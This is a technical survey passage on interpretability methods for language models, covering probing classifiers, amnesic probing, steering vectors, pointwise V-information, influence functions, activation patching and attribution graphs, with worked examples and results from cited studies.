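Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. K is the share of these pairs ranked correctly. The model's probabilities rank three pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375, while the probe ranks all eight correctly, for a K of 1. Yet every probe score is below 0.5, so a yes-or-no classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 would reject both right answers.

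The perfect ranking could also be luck, since one in 15 random orderings would put both right answers first. Luck is a less likely explanation for the results over about 1,700 questions and three models. The probes gave a higher average K than any score based on the models' output probabilities, for every model and type of question. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. But we can't be sure that the model had encoded the answer to any particular one of them.

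### Encoded but not needed

Even when a probe correctly predicts a property of an example, the model might not use that property on that example. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks can encode a property that doesn't help with their task.

One study trained networks to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It trained one version on a control dataset, a selection of 69,652 pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help the network choose between the three answers. For comparison, the study trained another network on the same number of pairs from the full collection, where tense did vary.

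The researchers then probed both networks for tense, using sentences in the past and the present. They did the same for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. These are the results for one type of network, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Property | Constant during training | Varied during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.79% | 82.93% |
| Number of the subject | 78.81% | 79.53% |
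| Number of the object | 75.48% | 76.11% |

A probe could detect tense almost equally well whether or not tense could have helped the network. The probe couldn't have succeeded by memorising verbs, because the verbs in its test sentences didn't occur in its training sentences.

Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, which is still above chance and almost equal for the two networks. One weakness is that the control dataset probably still contained some sentences in other tenses, because the program that selected the past-tense sentences matched existing tense labels only 89% of the time.

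An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters started with the same letter, and inserted a "c" later in a random half of the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information.

A probe's correct prediction of a sentence's tense is not evidence that the network used tense to reach its answer. A network may also use a property on only some examples. Tense matters for deciding whether "the shop will open" follows from "the shop opened", but not for deciding whether "a shop opened" does. Average probe accuracy would be the same whether the network used tense on every pair of sentences, on a few or on none.

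### The average effect of removing a property

One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove it from the activations and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

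Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This is high because BERT could see the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
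| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information from BERT didn't hurt its word prediction. Removing grammatical relations did the most damage, although the probe for them had the lowest accuracy. However, removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting as many random dimensions was almost as harmful.

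Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with the effect of removing a property. They give the rank correlation as 8.5, probably a misprint for 0.085, since a correlation can't exceed 1. This figure ignores the damage that random deletion causes. After subtracting that damage, the correlation in the published numbers is about 0.6, although with only six properties this could easily be chance. The phrase results show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee a large effect, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

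The method of removal matters too. *Amnesic Probing* used iterative nullspace projection. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later compared this algorithm with two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, which remove a property more precisely. Deleting random directions did more damage than iterative nullspace projection in two of three cases, but it did not do more damage than either newer method.

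The effects in the table are averages as well. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word hidden, so that BERT had to guess it from the rest of the sentence. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, a loss of 23.7 points. The loss was very different for different kinds of word:

| Hidden word | Before removal | After removal | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
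| Number | 40.3% | 33.4% | 6.9 |
| Noun | 42.9% | 34.3% | 8.7 |
| Verb | 46.7% | 35.0% | 11.7 |
| Pronoun | 70.3% | 33.2% | 37.1 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 82.3% | 16.6% | 65.7 |
| Conjunction, such as "and" | 78.0% | 4.3% | 73.7 |

None of the 12 word classes had a loss within six points of the average. BERT often replaced grammatical words with nouns, verbs or adjectives, replacing "and" with "rotate", for example. The loss for conjunctions is also an average, so it doesn't show what would happen to the "and" in a particular sentence.

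### Effects that cancel out

An average effect near zero can also hide changes in both directions. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 descriptions of patients or messages from them. The model recognised 65 of the 144 emergencies and other hazards. The researchers then tried to correct its mistakes by adding a vector to its activations. At a strength of 1, this corrected five missed hazards but caused the model to miss five it had previously recognised. The total stayed at 65, although the result changed for ten patients.

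A random vector of the same strength corrected seven missed hazards, so the five corrections may have had little to do with the chosen direction. At a strength of 10, the chosen vector clearly improved results on average, correcting 19 misses, but it also caused four new ones.

The paper also reports a 53-point gap between what the model encodes and what it does, calculated by subtracting the 45% of hazards that the model recognised from a probe's AUROC of 98.2%. These are different measures, so the gap means little. The dataset may also have helped the probe. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. By these counts, a probe that could only tell doctor-written cases from real patient messages would have an AUROC of about 83%.

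Adding the same vector to the activations for every input often has mixed effects. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to models' bias towards certain answer words, such as "A" over "B". A positive average is therefore weak evidence about one input unless the researcher also knows how much the effects vary.

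### Questions about the whole model

An average is the right measure for many questions, such as which layer of BERT carries the most information about syntax. That question is about the model in general, and a single sentence would be poor evidence because the sentence might be unusual, its label might be wrong, or the probe might be right by luck. Averages are also useful for choosing a probe to monitor thousands of conversations, because the user needs to know how many mistakes to expect.

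Ravichander and colleagues defend another use of probes, which is to learn what information a network's sentence vectors contain when a second system will take them as input. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the first network needed that information for its own task.

The researcher still has to choose an average that fits the question. Someone who asks which layer carries syntax could be asking where a probe can read it or where the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues found that when the words were visible, probes could read the 12 parts of speech with over 80% accuracy from every layer of BERT. But removing this information did the most damage at layer 11, where word accuracy fell 41 points further than with random deletion. When the words were hidden, the most important layers were around layer 3 and at layer 12. These are all sound population-level results, but they answer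 different questions.

Explaining a single prediction requires a different kind of method. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Kunz (2024) studied both probing and self-rationalisation, in which a model writes an explanation of its own answer. Such an explanation is about one example, but it may not be accurate. According to Kunz's page at Linköping University, its relation to the prediction is "speculative", and it can convincingly justify a wrong answer.

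## How can a probing result be traced back to individual examples?

A probe's accuracy is an average over individual predictions, and a researcher with the probe and its data can examine each prediction separately. The researcher can score each test example by how much its activation helped the probe, or look for the training examples or nearby labelled activations that account for a prediction. These methods can reveal a lot about the probe and its dataset, but much less about the probed model.

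### A score for each test example

A probe may be confident in an example's label just because the label is common. Pointwise V-information (PVI) corrects for this by comparing two classifiers of the same type:

PVI = −log₂ g₀(y) + log₂ g(y | x).

Here y is the correct label, and g is a classifier trained on the inputs and their labels. The classifier g₀ is trained on the labels alone, so it can learn only how common each label is. For a probe, the input x is an activation.

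Suppose half of the examples are positive, so g₀ gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. If the probe gives it only 0.1, the PVI is 1 − 3.32 = −2.32 bits, and ignoring the activation would have given a better prediction.

The mean pointwise V-information (PVI) across examples is the V-information, a population-level result. The V stands for the type of classifier, because information that one type can use may be useless to another. For example, encrypting a text doesn't remove the information about its topic, but most classifiers can no longer use it. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on nine examples and 0.1 on a tenth, the mean PVI is 0.53 bits, and only the individual scores show that the probe did badly on the tenth.

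Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced PVI. They trained whole language models on each task instead of probing frozen ones, but the formula is the same. One of their datasets was CoLA, in which each sentence has a label for whether it is grammatical. These are some of the sentences with the lowest PVI for BERT:

| Sentence | Label in CoLA | PVI in bits |
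|---|---|---|
| Wash you! | Ungrammatical | −4.62 |
| Cynthia chewed. | Ungrammatical | −3.51 |
| It is a golden hair. | Grammatical | −3.25 |
| John promise Mary to shave himself. | Grammatical | −2.61 |

"Cynthia chewed" has a PVI of −3.51, which means that BERT gave its label a probability about 11 times lower with the sentence as input than without it. The researchers think this label may be wrong, since "chew" doesn't always need an object. "Wash you!" is ungrammatical, so BERT's prediction was wrong there. A low PVI helps to find examples worth checking, but someone has to read them to tell whether the label or the prediction is wrong.

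PVI is also different from correctness. Suppose 80% of examples have the same label, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.6 for one of them. The prediction is correct, but its PVI is −0.42 bits. In practice the two are closely related. On three datasets, BERT's predictions started to go wrong when PVI fell to around 0.5 bits. Two of these datasets have three labels. If the labels are equally common, a PVI of 0.58 bits means the classifier gave the correct label a probability of one half, which guarantees a correct prediction unless another label ties with it.

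PVI scores are more reliable on some datasets than others. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, scores from different language models had correlations above 0.80, compared with only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that the models extract less information from CoLA, which makes the scores noisier. A researcher should therefore train the probe several times before concluding much from one example's score.

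PVI can also help find shortcuts. On SNLI, researchers gave BERT only the second sentence of each pair, which shouldn't be enough to tell whether it follows from the first. The mean PVI was still 0.55 to 0.59 bits for each label, about half the value with both sentences. In a dataset of offensive posts, a list of 50 words provided 0.49 of the 0.72 bits that BERT could extract from the full text. A researcher could make the same comparison for each example to see which labels a suspected shortcut is enough to predict.

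### The same example in another dataset

An example's PVI depends on the rest of the dataset, most simply because some datasets contain more of a given label than others. Suppose a probe assigns the positive label a probability of 0.95 for a certain sentence. The PVI is 0.93 bits if half of the dataset is positive, but only 0.08 bits if 90% of it is.

Changing the dataset may also change the probe itself. In the earlier example about sarcasm, an exclamation mark matched the label in 95% of dataset A. A probe that relies on the mark might give a sincere sentence with an exclamation mark a probability of 0.05 for its correct label, for a PVI of −3.32 bits. In a dataset where exclamation marks are uninformative, a probe that detects sarcasm might give the correct label a probability of 0.85 for the same sentence with the same activation, for a PVI of 0.77 bits.

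Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same point with "That was great!", which could appear in a dataset of restaurant reviews or one of film reviews. They expect its PVI to differ between the two, even with the same type of classifier. The hardness scores that Kunz and Kuhlmann used to split their data have the same limitation, since they also came from probes trained on one dataset.

PVI therefore gives each example a score, but that score still depends on the probing dataset. A low score may come from a wrong label, an unusual example, a shortcut that fails on this example, or an activation that lacks the information.

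### Information beyond a baseline

PVI compares an activation with no input. For parts of speech, it is often more useful to compare the activation with the word itself. Researchers usually do this by subtracting the score of a probe on static word vectors or layer 0, as in the earlier BERT example.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can be misleading when the layer and the baseline contain different information. A layer might represent what the context adds, such as that "book" is a verb in this sentence, but have lost most of what the word alone reveals. Because words rarely take their unusual tags, a probe on this layer could score below the baseline even though the layer contains information the baseline lacks.

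Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving the baseline to both probes. The first probe receives the baseline vector B joined to the activation h. The second receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their performance is

conditional V-information = mean of [log₂ g(y | B, h) − log₂ g(y | B, 0)].

The activation now has to contribute only what B is missing. They used layer 0 as the baseline and compared the two later layers of ELMo. The results are in bits:

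| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure had not settled which of these layers represents parts of speech better. When both probes can also use layer 0, the first layer still has slightly more information about parts of speech, but its advantage is half as large.

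The change was larger in RoBERTa, a twelve-layer variant of BERT. With the subtraction, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in layer 0 fades, while the rest persists much deeper into the network. The pattern for names and sentiment was the same with both methods.

Hewitt and colleagues report averages, but the difference inside the brackets also gives a score for each word. Suppose the baseline gives "verb" a probability of 0.1 for "book" in "she will book a room", and adding the activation raises it to 0.9. The activation contributes 3.17 bits. For the word "the", it might raise the probability of the correct tag from 0.99 to 0.995, which is less than 0.01 bits. If most words are more like "the", an average of 0.2 bits may come mainly from a small share of words for which context matters a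 lot.

### Splitting a score among the training examples

The scores described so far measure how well the probe does on an example. A researcher can find out why the probe makes a certain prediction by tracing it back to the examples the probe trained on. For a common type of linear probe, this tracing can be exact.

The probe in question is a logistic regression without a constant term. It has weights w, and it gives training example i a probability of being positive of pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · hᵢ)). The label yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights,

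(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, pᵢ) + λ‖w‖²,

where L is the usual logistic loss and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

−(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ + 2λw = 0.

Solving for w gives

w = Σ aᵢ hᵢ, with aᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ) / (2λn).

The probe's weights are therefore a weighted sum of its training activations. The score on a new activation t is

w · t = Σ aᵢ (hᵢ · t).

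Each term in the sum is one training example's contribution. It is large if the probe fits that example poorly (yᵢ − pᵢ is far from zero) and the example's activation is similar to t. If the activation points broadly the same way as t, a positive example raises the score and a negative one lowers it.

Here is a probe with three training examples, two numbers per activation and λ = 0.1. The new activation is t = (1, 2).

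| Example | Activation | Label | Probe's probability of "positive" | aᵢ | hᵢ · t | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | Positive | 0.87 | 0.213 | 2 | 0.426 |
| B | (0, 1) | Positive | 0.55 | 0.746 | 2 | 1.492 |
| C | (−1, 1) | Negative | 0.32 | −0.535 | 1 | −0.535 |

The contributions add up to 1.38, which gives t a 0.80 probability of being positive. A and B have the same dot product with t, but B contributes 3.5 times as much because the probe's prediction for B is uncertain.

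*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2018) proved a more general version of this result for neural networks whose last layer has such a penalty. In one example, an image model labelled an antelope as a deer. Many of the training images that counted most against "antelope" showed an antelope next to another animal and were labelled as the other animal. This suggests a specific problem in the training data that average accuracy wouldn't reveal.

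The formula holds only if training has reached the minimum, so Yeh and colleagues recommend a final round of more precise training. It is also only one way of dividing up the score. In the example above, the probe's weights are about (0.96, 0.21), which also equals 0.48 × A + 0.21 × B, a sum in which C contributes nothing. When there are more examples than dimensions, many sums can give the same weights. The formula gives the one that follows from the training equation, but its terms don't measure the effect of removing an example.

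### What would change without an example

Influence functions estimate that change directly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to machine learning. They ask what would happen to the loss on a test example if a training example z counted slightly more:

influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. Removing z reduces its weight in the training loss by 1/n, so the test loss changes by about −1/n times the influence.

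In this formula, a positive influence means that z makes the test prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

The same reasoning gives the change in a probe's score. For the logistic regression above, removing example i changes the score on t by about

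−(1/n) (yᵢ − pᵢ) (t · H⁻¹hᵢ).

Apart from the sign, this differs from the example's contribution in only one way. It has H⁻¹ where the contribution has 1/(2λ). The Hessian includes the other training examples, which partly hold the weights in place when one example disappears. For the three examples, the results are:

| Example | Contribution to the score | Estimated change if removed | Actual change after retraining |
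|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| B | 1.49 | −0.95 | −1.26 |
| C | −0.54 | +0.31 | +0.48 |

Both methods rank B first, but neither correctly estimates how large the change is. The contribution doesn't account for how the probe would adjust to the remaining examples. The influence estimate assumes a small change, but removing a third of the training data is a large one.

The estimate can be very accurate with more data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They removed the 500 most influential images for one test image, one at a time, retraining after each removal, and found the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Their method also found training images of a 7 that made the classifier less sure that another 7 was a 7, because the two looked different. A search for similar images of the same digit would have missed this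 effect.

Linear probes suit both methods well. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the decomposition covers only the last layer of a network, while influence functions can cover all of it. This limitation matters when explaining a whole network, but not for a linear probe, which has only one layer. Influence functions also assume that the loss has a single minimum, which is true of a penalised logistic regression but not of most neural networks. Since a linear probe usually trains quickly, a researcher can check the estimates by removing the most important examples and retraining.

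### Neighbours and clusters

A simpler approach is to look at the training activations closest to the new activation. If the ten nearest neighbours of "book" in some sentence are all verbs, this is evidence that the model represents it like a verb, and the researcher can read the ten sentences. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the label of the closest example, so it needs no training.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, developed a method that uses more of the geometry. They were concerned that results depend too much on the choice of classifier and on chance, because in one task the accuracy of the same classifier varied by as much as 8% between training runs. Their method, DirectProbe, groups labelled activations as follows:

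1. Each activation starts as its own cluster.
2. The algorithm finds the two closest clusters with the same label and tries to merge them.
3. It keeps the merged cluster only if the region spanned by its points doesn't overlap with a cluster that has a different label.
4. It repeats this until no more clusters can merge.

If each label has exactly one cluster, a linear boundary can separate every pair of labels. In four of the five models tested, the 17 part-of-speech tags formed 17 clusters, one per tag. The fifth model, RoBERTa-large, had 1,487 clusters.

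Despite that large difference, a linear classifier could still fit 99.97% of the training words in RoBERTa-large, compared with 100% in the other models. A single badly placed word can block a merge, so a few of them can break up the clusters. The number of clusters is therefore a strict test of perfect separability but doesn't measure well how close the labels are to being separable.

The distances between clusters are more informative. Across the layers of BERT, the smallest distance between two clusters with different labels rose and then fell, roughly in step with the best classifier's accuracy. Zhou and Srikumar also sorted pairs of labels into three groups by distance and counted the best classifier's mistakes in each. For parts of speech, 99% of mistakes were between labels in the closest group, but that group contained 102 of the 136 pairs. The result for relations between nouns is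 more convincing because 93% of mistakes fell in a group with only 20 of the 45 pairs.

The clusters can also be used to classify a new example by giving it the label of the closest cluster. This was always more accurate than using the single nearest neighbour, and on some tasks it was close in accuracy to the best trained classifier.

A researcher can compare an example's official label with the label of the cluster closest to its activation. In the phrase "our new mobile number", the dataset labels "our" as Gestalt, a general label for belonging to something. BERT's activation was closest to the cluster for Possessor, a narrower label for owning things that have monetary value and can change hands. Whether a phone number fits that definition is debatable, so the mismatch may come from the label. Zhou and Srikumar also say it is unclear whether BERT makes this distinction at all.

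Zhou and Srikumar (2023), in the later study *METAPROBE*, trained 1,010 classifiers on each dataset and recorded what share of them predicted each label from an example's activation. This can help diagnose mistakes like the one in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, where a probe labelled the name "Systems" as plural. If nearly all of a thousand probes make that mistake, the position of one probe's boundary is an unlikely cause. But all the probes train on the same dataset, so they may agree because they share a shortcut.

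Zhou and Srikumar then used the DirectProbe clusters to predict which labels the classifiers would choose. As expected, the choice depended on the example's distance from each cluster. But the classifiers also tended to avoid a cluster's label, even when the cluster was nearby, if adding the example to it would have moved the boundary a lot. A list of nearest neighbours can't show this effect. DirectProbe's main practical drawback is that it becomes extremely slow with more than 20,000 training examples.

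### Do different methods find the same examples?

*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) compared these approaches on versions of BERT trained for two tasks. The rankings from influence functions and similarity were only modestly correlated, so the methods often identified different training examples as important.

They then removed the top-ranked training examples for each of 50 test sentences, retrained the model, and measured how far the probability of its original prediction fell. The table shows the average fall on a sentiment task with 6,920 training sentences.

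| How the removed examples were chosen | 50 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Closest activations | 0.028 | 0.540 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 |
| Largest contributions (Yeh and colleagues' method) | 0.114 | 0.490 |

Removing 500 examples had a large effect with every selection method except random choice. The selected groups therefore matter, but 500 sentences are 7% of the training data, far too many to serve as an explanation. Removing 50 examples had a much weaker effect. On the other task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, removing the 50 most influential examples had about the same effect as removing 50 random ones (0.042 vs. 0.039).

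A few training examples with very large gradients can dominate the ranking that influence functions produce for every test example. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues used training sentences as the test examples, influence functions almost never ranked the identical sentence first, while distance between activations always did. This test favours similarity, because an example that the model fits well may have little influence even on itself. Still, a ranking that is nearly the same for every test example can't explain what is special about one of them.

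They also tested whether the methods can reveal a shortcut. Their model sometimes concluded that one sentence followed from another just because the two shared words. The average word overlap was 0.40 in a random selection of training pairs, 0.56 in the pairs ranked highest by distance, and only 0.43 in those ranked highest by influence functions. Dividing out the size of the gradients raised the influence-function average to 0.55, so influence functions can be adjusted to avoid the problem.

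Tracing a probe's predictions back to its training examples is probably most useful for finding shortcuts the probe may have learned. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained often flagged harmless requests such as "How to make a bread" as harmful. If most of the training prompts behind that prediction also began with "How to make", a researcher could test whether the probe relies on that phrase.

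### Influence in larger models

Researchers also use influence functions to trace a whole language model's behaviour to its training data. This is much harder than tracing a probe's prediction to the probing dataset. According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, storing the full Hessian for BERT would take about 12 petabytes, so researchers have to rely on approximations.

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested three such approximations on grammatical phenomena and factual knowledge by training small GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data. The high-influence examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the property in question. A researcher who traces a grammatical prediction this way may therefore find sentences that influenced the model but don't contain the construction.

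In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected the influence of training examples to a probe direction. They studied four language models that were learning to decline questions without a reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. They used influence functions to find the training examples that should most encourage or discourage this behaviour. Separately, they trained a linear probe to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, and measured how far each training example lay along the probe's direction.

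Influential examples of both kinds lay further towards "unanswerable" than the training data as a whole, but they weren't the most extreme. The probe and the influence scores therefore picked out related but different examples, so neither could replace the other. One likely reason is that the most extreme examples often already had a response that declined to answer, so the model had less to learn from them.

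The same experiments give a reason to be careful with influence scores. Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting an example or counting it twice, but making these changes to the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. In the smallest model, Luo and colleagues took the 2.5% of examples that, according to their scores, should most discourage declining to answer, and replaced their responses with ones that declined. The model then declined 49.0% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.4% originally and 38.5% after the same change to random examples. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

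### Do examples help people predict a model?

An example-based explanation also has to be useful to its reader. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, as part of their study of concept-based explanations. For each of ten photographs, participants had to work out which of four kinds of scene an image model had predicted. One group saw ten example images for each kind of scene. The others saw explanations based on 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", and marked which concepts were present.

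| Explanation | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Example images | 60.0% ± 30.2 | 11.6 seconds |
| 8 concepts | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 46.2 seconds |

People did fairly well with every kind of explanation, since guessing would be right 25% of the time. The differences between the groups are too small to show that concepts work better. With about 31 people per group, the 4.8-point gap between examples and 8 concepts would have a standard error of about 7 points.

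The comparison also favoured concepts. For the concept groups, the researchers calculated the answer from the concepts that people had marked, and they used only photographs for which marking the concepts perfectly would give the right answer. Every group had some explanation, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done with the photograph alone.

The example images showed what the model usually predicts for each kind of scene. They weren't the training images behind a particular prediction, and those might be more helpful or more confusing. The wide spread suggests that the same examples can be clear to one person and of little use to another.

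### What the examples explain

The main limit of these methods is that they explain the probe's prediction but don't, by themselves, show which properties the probed model uses, because a model can encode a property without using it.

In the formulas, the contribution of a training example depends on its label, its activation, the new activation and the size of the penalty. None of these depends on the layers after the one the probe reads. If a researcher replaced the weights in the later layers with random numbers, the model's output would become meaningless, but the list of important training examples would stay the same.

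The list can also change while the model and its activations stay the same. Suppose the researcher uses the difference between the class means as the probe direction instead of fitting a logistic regression. Every example then counts equally within its class. For the three examples above, the contributions become 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, so B is no longer more important than A.

Some probes may be closer than others to what the model uses. Directions near the difference of means worked better for steering, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses that difference for a similar reason to trace how a model forms a concept. This evidence comes from experiments that changed the activations. Looking at which training examples each probe relied on wouldn't have shown which direction the model used.

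## What can be learned by studying the model on one input at a time?

To find out what the later layers do with an activation on a particular input, researchers have to study the model's own computation. Tracing a probe's prediction to its training examples doesn't show this. Researchers can swap activations between two inputs, trace the steps that lead to an output, or train a second model to describe an activation in words. These methods give results about single inputs, but researchers have to choose the inputs, and the results may not hold for others.

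### Swapping activations between two inputs

In an interchange intervention, or activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the output changes in the way the copied information should change it, the model probably uses that information on the first input.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. The researcher also runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies the activation at that location, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9, into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output of that run becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

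The choice of the second input matters. With (2, 1, 6), the copied sum would be 3, the same as before, so the output would stay at 6 whether or not the network used that location.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a network on which probing would be misleading. It has three internal units, which compute x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies only the second unit. A probe could read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit never affects the output.

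### Where probes and interventions disagreed

The researchers then compared the two methods on a version of BERT that they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways, and BERT classified 88.5% of the test pairs correctly. One way to solve the task is to work out how the matching phrases are related and then combine these relations. In one pair, for example, the grammatical objects are "odd idea" and "idea", and the first is a narrower category. Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT computes this relation between the objects and uses it to answer.

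They took 1,000 sentence pairs that BERT had classified correctly, which gave a million combinations of a first and a second input. For each combination, they calculated what the answer should be if the relation between the objects came from the second input, and compared this with BERT's answer after the swap. The swap worked for the largest group of examples when it was made in layer 4, at the adjective in the first sentence's object.

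Linear probes found the relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps identified only a few locations. Using selectivity instead of accuracy made no real difference. Selectivity was close to zero for words such as "every" and "no", but only because there are so few of these words that a probe can easily memorise random labels for them.

A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a location that fails the test may still matter. If the model stores the same information in two places, replacing one copy may change nothing. The copied activation also contains other information about the second input, which could disturb the answer.

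One of the measures was also lenient. It was the size of the largest group of examples in which a swap between any two gave the expected answer, but only one swap in the group had to call for a different answer. BERT could therefore pass many of these tests by keeping its answer the same. The researchers also reported success rates only for swaps that should change the answer, which avoids this problem.

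### Averaging over pairs

A swap gives a result for one pair of inputs, but averaging over many pairs can hide that result, as in amnesic probing. Suppose swaps raise the score of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 2 for half of the pairs and lower it by 2 for the other half. The mean effect is 0, just as it would be if the swaps never did anything. The mean absolute effect is 2, which shows that the location matters but not on which inputs it helps.

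Averaging can also merge different mechanisms. Many researchers look for a circuit, a small subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. They usually score every connection on every example, average each connection's scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this approach on a mix of examples from two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them.

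The table shows how well each circuit reproduced the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 5% of its connections. A score of 1 means the circuit favoured the right answer as strongly as the full model, and 0 means it did no better than a baseline with every component disabled.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
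| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed examples worked on both tasks, although neither of the other two circuits worked on the other's task. Almost all of its connections (98%) also appeared in at least one of those two circuits. It therefore combined two mechanisms, but this could not be seen from its high scores. A researcher who mistook the mixed examples for a single task could easily have concluded that the model solves every example the same way.

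### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to a model's output on one prompt, and how they affected one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers made the graph as follows:

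1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, with 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded the active features. They kept the original model's attention, which moves information between tokens, and added a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 3, for example, and each unit added 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, its contribution would be 1.5.
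4. They removed the weakest contributions and grouped similar features by hand.

The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and paths from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model therefore seems to have used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut on the same prompt. A probe for "Texas" could have shown that the model encoded Texas, but not that this encoding contributed to the answer.

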